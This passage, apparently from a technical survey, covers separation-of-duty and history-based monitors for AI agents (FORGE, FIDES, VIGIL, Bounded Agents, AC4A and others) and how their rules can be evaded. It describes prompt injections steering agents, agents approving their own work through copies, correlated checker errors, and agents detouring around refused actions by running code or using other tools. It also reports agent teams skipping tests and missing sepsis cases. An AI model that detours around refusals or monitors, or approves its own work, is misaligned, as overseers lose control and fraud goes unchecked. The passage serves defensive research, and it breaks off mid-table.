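The rule uses the same x throughout, so validating the final output doesn't satisfy it for the motion estimate. Similarly, verifying the delivery for invoice B shouldn't let anyone pay invoice A. To apply such a rule, VIGIL has to track each value from one call's output to another call's arguments.

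On 152 agent runs already labeled for rule violations, VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. It beat the best competing system by 15.8 points on a standard score that combines these two measures. In 216 executions of real skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, it found 34 confirmed violations. One was caused by a defect in how NVIDIA's skills fit together, which NVIDIA acknowledged.

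VIGIL scored lower than Agent-C, which had a perfect score, but its test was harder. VIGIL had to turn a skill's written instructions into formal rules and a raw log into meaningful events, and a mistake in either step could make its verdict differ from the label. If the same proportions held in everyday use, about one alarm in ten would block something legitimate.

### Recording events or labelling data

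Suppose a user asks the accounts agent to forward the newest message in the shared mailbox to Priya, a supervisor in the same department. A monitor with the rule "no email after reading untrusted text" blocks this because the agent has read the inbox. But the user chose the recipient, and Priya is already allowed to read the mailbox. If the model never saw the message's text, nothing in it could have changed where it was sent.

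A monitor can permit this if it labels each piece of data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, the system that Prudentia later extended. FIDES gives each value one label for who may read it and another for whether its source is trustworthy. It keeps the message hidden in a variable, so the context window stays trusted and the agent can pass the variable to `send_email` as the text, with Priya's address as the recipient. If an attacker had written the message, Priya would receive a strange email, but it would not go to anyone else.

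The advantage disappears when the agent must read a message to decide what to do. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of calls and one final response would work whatever the data contained. Forwarding the newest message nearly qualifies, but "do the tasks on my to-do list" does not. When a task does depend on the data, FIDES can send the text to a separate model that has no tools and, like a branch in APPA, can answer only in a fixed form. If that isn't enough, the agent must open the variable and accept the restrictions that follow.

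Labelling complicates the model's work. With the security rules off, hiding data in variables reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 6.3%. But with the rules applied to both agents, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1, and it stopped every attack. Both models are now old. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the same approach to a command shell, which would be relevant to tools like `run_code`.

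Palumbo and colleagues compared two kinds of data rule directly, with FORGE enforcing both. The first kind, taken from FIDES, restricts the agent once anything untrusted is in its context. The second examines the source of each argument, so the agent may still email an address that the user supplied. In each configuration, a GPT-4o agent made 485 attempts at ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 4,745 under attack. The system repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a mild defence:

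| Added protection | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack | Attacks that took effect | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Shortlist of tools chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| Rules about the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% | 10.2 s |
| Rules about each argument | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% | 7.7 s |

The two sets of data rules were about equally secure, but the agent completed almost twice as many tasks when the rules examined each argument. The 33.2% figure is not a fair estimate for FIDES itself, because the agent in this test didn't hide untrusted text in variables. In Kolluri and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o with FIDES completed about half of the tasks without human help.

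Rules about arguments also take a lot of work to write. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the largest file. The agent gets the file's name from a list that a tool returned, so checking where the name came from can't show whether it's the right file. FORGE has to find the largest file itself and compare it with the agent's choice. After deleting that file, the agent could read the list again and delete the next largest, so the researchers added another rule to prevent that. The rules still didn't cover price limits on hotels, and in a few runs without the repeated request, an attacker got the agent to book the most expensive hotel.

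Agents rarely recovered from refusals in this experiment. In tasks with no attack, they completed 36 of the 151 runs in which the rules about arguments blocked a call, and only 10 of the 287 in which the rules about the whole context did. In the airline and retail tests, agents had recovered more than three-quarters of the time. An agent can ask for a missing confirmation, but it can't undo having read a stranger's text. A refusal with a clear explanation is often enough when the problem is the order of steps, but when the problem is the source of the data, the agent needs another way to do the job, such as an isolated branch or a person's approval.

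### What the checks depend on

A monitor can enforce its rules only on calls it intercepts. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several common agent frameworks and web requests made through two popular libraries, but a program that opens its own network connection can bypass it. VIGIL can't observe what happens inside a script that doesn't make tool calls.

History-based checks can also fail because of timing. FORGE must record an event before anything else uses it, so if one function starts several tasks at once, FORGE may check a call against an incomplete graph. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent works. In an accounts office, though, Ben might increase the amount on an invoice after Agent-C has checked the payment but before the money goes out.

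The facts in the record must be correct too. FORGE's airline rules require a customer's confirmation before the agent changes a booking, but they accept a confirmation from anywhere in the conversation, even if the customer was agreeing to something else. Its stricter retail rules can tie an earlier confirmation to a particular order. SEAgent depends on its labels, which a language model proposed and people checked. The labels don't change during a run, so a tool that reads email has the same label whether the message comes from a colleague or a stranger.

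Some of the facts that the rules rely on are matters of judgement. In another FORGE demonstration, a manager's assistant asks an employee's personal assistant when the employee is free. The answer is allowed to include times, but not the reasons the employee is busy. A language model checks each answer, and it caught a first draft that mentioned doctor's appointments and a family dinner. Palumbo and colleagues admit that cleverly worded text could get past it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving each basic fact a probability and carrying the uncertainty through the rules. Someone would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept before allowing a payment.

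The formal rules must match the written policy. Both τ²-bench policies tell the agent to make only one tool call at a time, but FORGE's hand-written Datalog rules left this out. In the airline tests, agents made several calls at once in 34.5% of tool-using turns without FORGE and 34.0% with it.

A translation can also be too strict. The airline lets customers with insurance cancel a booking for certain reasons, such as illness. One language model translation of this policy required an accepted reason for every cancellation, which blocked customers who were entitled to cancel on other grounds. The researchers had compared the translation with recorded decisions, but they missed the error because the record contained no legitimate cancellations.

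### Order without separation

Most of these tests concern the order of steps or the movement of data. They show that a monitor can use an agent's history without slowing it down much, but they say less about whether a second party took part. This table gives the rule from each system that comes closest to separation of duty:

| System | Rule | Could one agent satisfy it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Get the customer's confirmation before certain changes | Possibly, because the agent calls the tool that records the confirmation |
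| FORGE, drug labels | Get a supervisor's approval before reading | Almost, because it could keep asking until the approval came |
| FORGE, company projects | Get a vice-president's approval before sharing with a client | No, if only the vice-president can give it |
| SEAgent | An unverified agent may not cause a sensitive call | Yes, if the agent is verified |
| VIGIL | Validate a result before using it | Yes, by running the validation itself |

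FIDES isn't in the table because its rules restrict where data may go and what it may influence, without dividing a task between parties.

The languages could express more than the researchers tested. FORGE records which agent sent a message and which user it acts for, so the company could write a rule against paying one's own invoices:

Deny(a) :- Authorises(a, i, p), Entered(i, p)

Here i is an invoice and p is a party. Agent-C's events don't include who made the call, but its rules can read a tool's database, so a rule could look up who entered the invoice in the payment system's records.

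FORGE should also get that fact from the payment system. Its graph shows what may have influenced a call, but separation of duty depends on who did the earlier work, whether or not that work influenced the call. An agent that entered an invoice last week might authorise the payment today in a new session, and nothing in the graph would connect the two actions. The problem is more serious in SEAgent, which clears its graph after every user request and then has a language model choose which earlier events to restore. If a user asked the agent to enter an invoice and later asked it to pay, the record of the first action might be missing when SEAgent checked the second.

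The two FORGE approval rules in the table are similar in Datalog because each checks for a recorded approval. But in the drug-label test, the refusal message included an instruction to keep calling the approval tool until it succeeded. The 15 correct runs therefore show that agents can follow an approval procedure, but not that a supervisor would have caught a bad request. The other rule requires a vice-president's approval, which comes from outside the agents, and an agent can't replace it by rewording a request. Palumbo and colleagues present this rule only as a demonstration and do not measure how often a vice-president would approve something harmful.

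## What counts as a second party when the actors are AI agents?

Separation of duty deters fraud because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice, and asking a colleague to help is risky. The colleague may refuse, report the request, or confess later. A dishonest operator of an AI agent takes much less risk, because anyone who can start one agent can usually start another. The new agent may refuse an obvious fraud, but a forged invoice looks to it like ordinary work.

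Ferraiolo and colleagues limited users to people, though their formulas would work unchanged for agents. When the users are people, two names in a record are fairly good evidence that two parties looked at the work, because people have separate memories, judgement and interests. Two names are weaker evidence when the users are agents, which can have different names and share almost everything else.

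Agents are also easy to copy. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that one agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes Sybil attacks, in which one agent poses as many parties to mislead a process that counts them. A rule that every payment needs two approvals is open to this attack because it counts approvers.

### Approving one's own request

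By routing requests through each other, agents can get around the rule that stops a person from approving her own request. Suppose the accounts agent enters an invoice and tells another agent that it is valid and ready to pay. If the other agent relies on that message, the accounts agent has in effect approved its own request. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, cites an industry analysis that identifies this as the weak point of the whole approach.

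Telling a model to seek approval does not reliably stop it from permitting dangerous operations. Jing instructed three language models, including Claude Opus 5, to require explicit approval before any dangerous operation, and then asked them to rule on 150 cases five times each. They permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as the approval and permitted every dangerous operation. Jing therefore puts the decision in software outside the model, but does not study collusion between agents.

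Agents can also ask the wrong party. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a red-team test in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the system. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email but checked the owner's identity by requesting confirmation from the possibly compromised account.

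Software can block the simplest kinds of self-approval. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing documents that agents read, has a mode in which nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they are a reviewer. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, lets an agent grant permissions to agents it creates but never to itself. However, a rule that only compares identities would let a copy of an agent approve that agent's work under a different name.

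### Do copies make the same mistakes?

Even without any collusion, a copy may overlook whatever the original overlooked. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give a formula for this. If two agents each miss a share p of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then:

Pr[both miss] = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Suppose two agents check each invoice, and each misses 10% of the false ones. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of false invoices get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their mistakes, 5.5% do. With a correlation of 1, 10% do, so the second agent's check adds nothing.

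Adding more checkers helps less than one might expect. If n checkers have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the checkers are together worth fewer than two independent checkers, however many the company adds. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

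Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, which are now old. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more in their errors when they shared a developer, but also when they were more accurate, which suggests that switching vendors may help less as models improve.

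*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a later experiment, helps explain the pattern. It asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around that model's average for the question. Averaging more answers from one model would therefore remove random variation but not the model's usual error. These errors were strongly correlated between models, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

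Using a different model still helps somewhat. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted errors in code and documents. Reviewers running the same model in a fresh context did better on code, while a different model did better on documents. One review of each kind found more errors than two by the same model, though the researchers made that comparison after the fact.

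A copy of an agent can sometimes catch the original's error because it has a different job. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a checker can concentrate on one claim and look up a source the original agent never consulted. For example, an agent that entered 50 invoices may have missed a wrong price on one, but a copy asked only to compare that price with the purchase order could find it.

### The case for separate agents

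Microsoft recommends separate agents where work crosses a compliance boundary. Jing reports Microsoft's example from financial services, in which one agent prepares transactions and another validates them. Separating the agents can help even if both run on the same model. If an agent reads strangers' emails but cannot release money, it cannot turn an injected instruction into a payment by itself. The attacker must also get a transaction past the validating agent, which may never see the email.

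That protection depends on the validating agent having other evidence. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small models that checked proposed payments. Each model read one of three independent records, such as an invoice or the company's own file on the supplier. Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved worked through one record and fooled only the models that read it. Using several model families gave no protection if they all read the forged record.

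Zanolini therefore proposes counting sources instead of votes. A payment can go ahead only if the models approving it have read at least two sources between them. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked fewer correct payments (0.9% versus 7.4%).

The rule failed when one planted note misled so many models into rejecting correct payments that the remaining approvers had all read the same source. Adding an ordinary program that compares the fields of the records fixed this in the tests. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were also much harder to mislead, ignoring such notes in all but one case. None of these checks would stop a dishonest employee from requesting a payment whose records all matched.

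Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade a checker's independence from 0 to 3 on three points: who controls it, what components it shares with the agent it checks, and who could have altered its evidence. Its overall grade is the lowest of the three. If the validating agent runs on another company's model but reads only the accounts agent's own summary, it gets a zero. It would score higher if it read the warehouse's own delivery record instead.

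### Why teams may check less

Dividing a job can also leave nobody responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible to see which one the agents would sacrifice.

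Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager divided it into eight parts for a team. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

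A second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, gave a different ranking. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A company could not have used a test of one agent, or even of the same team on another task, to predict how a team would behave.

The researchers used a model to read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the gap across all the models from 24.1 points to 3.9. They explained much less of the gap in the news task.

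The experiment's closest equivalent to two-party approval was requiring a reviewer to approve each part. This did not reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead and have the manager write a safety specification. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by 31.8 percentage points over an ordinary team. Naming a safety lead without the specification raised it by 26.4 points.

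This remedy is awkward for separation of duty, because the lead could change any file in any part. In the accounts department, an agent with that much power could enter, verify and pay a fraudulent invoice by itself. The company might instead have one party check the whole payment, with the power to stop it but not to enter invoices or release money. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with only that power, and they tested only Claude models.

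### Whose history should count?

History-based rules need an identity to attach the history to. Suppose the supervisor Priya gives agent X the task of processing the day's invoices, and X enters invoice A. Another supervisor, Omar, gives tasks to agents of his own. The company forbids any party from authorising an invoice that it entered. The table shows which later attempts to authorise invoice A the monitor would allow, depending on which identity counts as the party:

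| Who tries to authorise invoice A | Session | Agent instance | Model | Delegating human | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, in a new session of the same task | Allowed | Denied | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| A copy of X, in the same task | Allowed | Allowed | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| A copy of X, in a new task from Priya | Allowed | Allowed | Denied | Denied | Allowed |
| An agent on another model, in a new task from Priya | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Denied | Allowed |
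| A copy of X, in a task from Omar | Allowed | Allowed | Denied | Allowed | Allowed |

Here each agent instance has a permanent identifier, each copy runs in its own session, and everything done for one request belongs to one task.

Attaching history to the session gives the weakest protection. Attaching it to the agent instance is better, but only if instances are hard to create, because a copy started by Priya or X would have no history.

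Treating every agent on one model as a single party addresses shared errors. But a company whose agents all run on the same model would then need a person or another model to authorise every invoice an agent entered. The rule would also let Priya get both signatures for a fraud by using two models.

Counting the delegating human as the party best fits the classical purpose of separation of duty, because a fraud would again need two people. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) similarly attaches an agent's violations to its operator, so that registering the agent again does not erase them. But if Priya and Omar both use copies of X that read the same forged invoice, two human names in the record do not amount to two independent checks. For agents that start on a timer, the company must also decide which person is responsible.

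Attaching history to the task stops agents from evading the rule by dividing up a request. But Priya could still evade it by making two requests, one to enter the invoice and another to pay it.

The company can use more than one kind of identity. For payments, the monitor could require the two agents to have different delegating humans and check that the second agent has read a record the first could not alter. It would still record each agent's model and instance, so that the company could find other affected payments if either turned out to be faulty.

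### Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that keeps one history for a whole session, including any sub-agents. An agent therefore cannot escape a rule by delegating part of a forbidden combination to a sub-agent.

Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the pairs of action types that may not occur together (X). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope of the new agent's role:

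S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and every prohibition that appears in either. The system also sets six limits, called budgets, which cannot increase during delegation. They cover delegation depth, potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, the mixing of domains, and computing costs.

For the accounts agent, X could contain the pair (enter, authorise). If the agent enters an invoice, the system adds "enter" to the session's history. It then refuses any request from that agent or its sub-agents to authorise a payment.

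Muruaga proves that no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome needs at least one pair in X. One action of the pair would have to come second, and the system would refuse it because the other was already in the history. The proof depends on three assumptions:

- X contains at least one necessary pair for every forbidden outcome.
- The system decides requests one at a time, even when several agents are working.
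- The prohibitions stay the same throughout the session.

In one test, a complete list of pairs stopped all 544 simulated attempts to steal data, but removing one pair let 39.9% succeed. In another test, Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the result did not depend on the model resisting the attack. Protection reduced the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type, to zero.

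The protection lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when the test simulated human approvals. Each decision took less than a millisecond.

Bounded Agents fits separation of duty imperfectly. It prohibits pairs of action types regardless of which invoice they involve, so entering invoice A would also stop the session from authorising invoice B. The person who starts the session can lift a prohibition by declaring a task that explicitly includes both actions, as Priya could by asking an agent to enter and pay an invoice. The cross-session objection to the RBAC standard also applies, since Muruaga's own tests confirm that an attacker can split a prohibited pair between two sessions.

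Muruaga also proves that a sub-agent cannot cause more damage than the agent that delegated to it. That result compares a sub-agent with its parent, so it does not by itself limit what two sub-agents of the same parent can do together.

### When two agents share one limit

Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates to two purchasing agents and permits each to buy one. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two.

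A shared record of the limit is not enough if checking it and updating it are separate steps:

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Items left on the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks the limit | | 1 |
| 2 | | Checks the limit | 1 |
| 3 | Buys an item | | 0 |
| 4 | | Buys an item | −1 |

Each check was correct when the agent made it. To prevent the second purchase, the system must check the limit and reserve the item in one indivisible step. If q is the quantity an agent wants, the rule is:

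If used + reserved + q ≤ limit, add q to reserved; otherwise refuse.

No other request can come between the check and the reservation. If agent A reserves the only item, agent B's request fails before B contacts the shop.

*Global Coherence* (2026) proves that agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending. Two agents sharing an unspent budget of 10 can each pass their own check and spend 6, for a total of 12. A company can prevent this with a common ledger or by dividing the budget in advance, say into two shares of 5. Dividing it avoids coordination, but an agent that needs 6 can't borrow what the other leaves unspent. A limit of one item can't be divided, so it would have to go to one agent.

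Putting a budget in each agent's credentials may not achieve either of these. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, treats the budget in a credential as a ceiling for that credential and leaves the running total to other software. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of agents overrunning their budgets and proposes code in which splitting a budget uses up the original, so an agent can't accidentally spend a part it has given away.

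Retries cause similar trouble, because if agent A's purchase times out, the shop may still have completed it. Zhou and Zhang recommend giving every attempt at the same purchase the same identifier, so that the shop can recognise a repeat. But an agent may respond to a timeout by changing the order or trying another tool, and the new request may not carry the old identifier. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) keeps the reserved amount out of the spendable balance until there is proof of the outcome.

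Separation of duty needs the same kind of reservation, just as two clerks must be prevented from issuing the same cheque at once. Object-based separation in effect limits each party to one type of operation on each invoice, and two copies of the accounts agent that count as one party share that limit.

### A person as the second party

If an agent's actions are recorded in the history of the human who delegated them, Priya cannot approve an invoice that her own agent entered. That makes sense if the danger is that Priya is dishonest. If the danger is an agent's mistake or an injected instruction, she can be a real second party, because she does not share the agent's model or context window. But she has to check the invoice properly, and users of coding agents tend to click yes when asked for approval.

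High approval rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is more informative because it included actions that went beyond what the task required. People approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions they were shown when the software asked about every action, and 66.8% when it asked only where their own written policies called for a decision. Because the policies determined which actions people saw, the experiment doesn't show that writing a policy made anyone less careful. Even at the lower rate, a person would be a weak defence against a fraudulent payment.

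Reviewers also disagree about what is risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) had people label 125 agent actions and found only moderate agreement (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It argues that companies should treat reviewers' attention as a limited resource, since a reviewer who gets 500 requests a day is likely to start approving them automatically.

Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 cases, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners gave up reviewing because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. It warns developers not to take repeated approval as a sign of trust.

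People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be watching it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often. Relying on interruption may work for code, which a programmer can usually repair, but it may come too late once an agent has released a payment.

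A company could ask for fewer approvals and make each one more useful. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. For a large payment, Priya should see the recipient, the amount and the warehouse's delivery record. If she sees only the agent's summary, anything that misled the agent can mislead her too.

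The company can also measure whether she is checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. It also recommends giving them some deliberately incorrect proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. For example, the company could occasionally send Priya an invoice for 100 chairs with a delivery record for 10. If she often approves such payments, requiring her signature does not provide a second check.

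## What happens when an agent can reach the same effect through an action no rule names?

The accounts agent pays an invoice by calling `authorise_payment`, so a monitor can block that call when the agent entered the invoice itself. If the agent can also run code, it can pay the same invoice with a program that contacts the payment service directly, and the monitor records only a call to `run_code`. Priya never receives a request to approve, so even careful checks would not catch the payment.

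### Why separation rules need a closed list

Each separation rule applies to a fixed list of operations. For example, an object-based separation rule that lists enter, verify and authorise stops a party that has entered an invoice from verifying or authorising it. Running a program is not on the list, so the rule doesn't apply even if the program pays an invoice.

The history also becomes unreliable. If the agent enters invoice A by running a program, the monitor has no record of that step, so it later lets the agent call `authorise_payment` for the same invoice.

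Adding `run_code` to the list doesn't solve this. If the company treated it as performing all three steps on every invoice, running one harmless spreadsheet program would bar the agent from working on any invoice. If it were treated as performing none of them, the agent could still use code to get around the rule.

Sandhu's clerks could change the database only through approved transactions, but many agents have a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) asked a commercial coding agent to list its tools in one session and classify them by ten kinds of effect, such as writing a file or contacting a person. The agent listed 143 tools.

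Takashita then worked out what would happen if someone removed every named tool for an effect but left the shell. Five of the ten effects would remain possible, including changing the code repository and reaching the network. The other five, such as publishing something or starting another agent, needed credentials that the shell didn't have. Removing only the shell would eliminate just one effect, because named tools covered the other nine. These results suggest that withholding a credential can be more effective than removing a tool, though they come from a single session in which the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions.

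*Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that blocking the file-deletion tool didn't prevent deletions while the agent had unrestricted shell access. The development team had to write its safety policy for the whole set of tools. It kept the shell, with several safeguards, because the agent needed it to run tests and build software.

### Three mismatches between names and effects

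An effect is the change or disclosure that a call causes, whatever the tool's name. Several tools may have the same effect. An accounts department might have a payment tool, a web page for urgent payments and a bulk upload that pays a file of invoices, so a rule that names only the payment tool would leave the agent two other ways to pay.

In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) propose that once the software refuses an effect, no later call in the session may produce it through any tool. They tested this on four models by adding a memory of refused effects and changing the wording of refusals. Without this defence, agents got around 63% of high-risk refusals; with it, they got around none. They still recovered from 82% of ordinary faults, compared with 83% without the defence. The memory can help only if the software recognises that a different tool would cause the refused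 effect.

One tool may also have many effects. `send_email` usually sends a message, but it could make a payment if the bank accepts instructions by email. A monitor can prevent that by comparing the recipient's address with a list. It can't do the same for `run_code`, whose argument is an entire program. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) concludes that no check on the arguments can make such a tool safe.

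A tool's behaviour may also change while its name stays the same. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) points out that a provider can change the code on its server without telling the user, and that MCP software typically doesn't recheck a tool's definition after the user has approved it. The paper proposes that providers sign each version of a tool's definition, but a signature on the definition wouldn't reveal a change made only to the code.

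Changes like this are common, though few are likely to be malicious. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 tool servers in the public MCP registry. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same, and 4.2% had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't record the definitions of individual tools, so these figures exclude changes to what the tools do.

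Checking whether a tool's behaviour has changed can interfere with ordinary work. *ProbeID* (2026) compares a tool's replies to test requests with replies recorded earlier. In an experiment where tools changed their behaviour but kept their names, this check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%, but the agent completed only 9 of 16 tasks instead of 15. The check is difficult partly because some replies are supposed to change, such as those from a tool that reports current conditions.

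### When do the controls preserve the policy?

Zhou and Zhang give a condition that covers all three mismatches:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the policy that someone approved.
- M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that put the policy into practice.
- E(M(P)) is every effect those credentials and checks would allow, whether or not it ever happens.
- α translates each effect into the policy's terms.
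- ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. For a rule that depends on history, this means whole sequences of actions.

In other words, every effect that the controls allow must, once translated into the policy's terms, be something the policy permits.

Suppose the accounts agent works under object-based separation and has entered invoice 4711. Ben entered invoice 4712, and a warehouse worker has verified both deliveries. The machine that runs the agent's programs stores the password for the payment system.

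| What the agent might do next | In the policy's terms | Policy permits it? | Controls allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call `authorise_payment` for 4712 | Authorise 4712 | Yes | Yes |
| Call `authorise_payment` for 4711 | Authorise 4711 | No | No |
| Run a program that adds up a spreadsheet | None of the three steps | Yes | Yes |
| Run a program that pays 4711 | Authorise 4711 | No | Yes |

The last row violates the condition, although the monitor has correctly enforced every rule it was given. The condition depends on what the agent could do, so a year of runs without such a program wouldn't show that the controls were adequate. The condition also doesn't account for lost work, since controls that blocked every action would satisfy it.

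Restrictions can disappear even without a general tool like `run_code`. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user lets an agent send a particular summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. But the system issues a credential that allows the agent to send any mail, so the mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

Software can check the condition automatically if three requirements are met. The policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects must be written in a language where every query has a definite answer, such as Datalog. The translation α must include every resource a call could affect, though it may include extra ones. And no effect may bypass the checks. For `run_code`, α would have to include everything the agent's machine can reach, because nobody can list in advance what an arbitrary program will do. The most direct way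 to satisfy the condition is therefore to reduce what the machine can reach.

For more predictable tools, Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts". A contract would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send and to whom, and the changes it may make. If `enter_invoice` began sending supplier details to an outside credit agency, its contract would have to change even if its name and arguments did not. The company would then have to decide whether the agent's existing permission covered the new disclosure. A contract that leaves out an effect could let a violation through, while one that lists effects the tool can't have could block legitimate work. Contracts are still a proposal, and they would be hardest to write for outside services whose code the company can't inspect.

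### Attaching permissions to resources

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built a system that does part of this translation. A permission in AC4A combines an action with a resource, such as reading the June 2026 section of a calendar. It doesn't mention a tool. Each application supplies a permission function, which takes the name and arguments of a call and returns the permissions that the call needs. For example, a request for calendar events from 1 to 31 January 2024 needs:

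Year(2024)::Month(January), read

AC4A then subtracts each permission the agent has from the permissions the call needs, and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent with permission to read June asks for June and July, July remains, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what is missing.

Mapping tools to permissions works well when several tools have the same effect. The accounts department could map its payment tool, its web page and its bulk upload to one permission to pay a particular invoice. A monitor that checks the call history could then count all three as the same operation. AC4A also covers websites, by hiding parts of a page that the agent has no permission to read or use.

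Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a simple game and on a flight booking that involved Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. After the user let the agent read June's calendar, AC4A stopped it from reading July's and from adding an event in June. It also blocked the agent from booking a flight until the user approved that specific flight. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstrations show that the checks work but not how often an attack would succeed.

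AC4A depends on the permission functions being correct. If a function lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A will allow the extra access. The paper's sample function for a calendar infers the action from words in the call's name and treats any unfamiliar name as a read, so a call named `cancel_event` would need only read permission. AC4A has a similar gap on websites, where any unmapped part of a page stays visible.

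AC4A's permissions are also too broad for some payments because they can't directly express a limit such as "pay up to $200". Each permission lasts until someone removes it, so an agent allowed to change one appointment could later use the same permission to delete another appointment that day. The researchers suggest single-use permissions as a possible solution.

### Checking the object itself

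Even a specific file name may lead to a different file, and a familiar command may do something unexpected because of settings stored elsewhere. Commey's system for coding agents, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), therefore works out which file, program or network address a request would actually affect before deciding whether to allow it, then checks again at the moment of use.

The agent runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment enforced by the operating system. It can use files, programs or the network only through a separate program called a broker. The broker can allow a request, refuse it or hold it for a person to review. Programs that the broker starts run in sandboxes with restrictions drawn from the same policy.

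Commey tested this with 74 scripted attacks, which assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent. The table compares ZTAC with simpler protections. The ordinary work consisted of 46 single operations and 7 longer workflows:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 46 | 7 |
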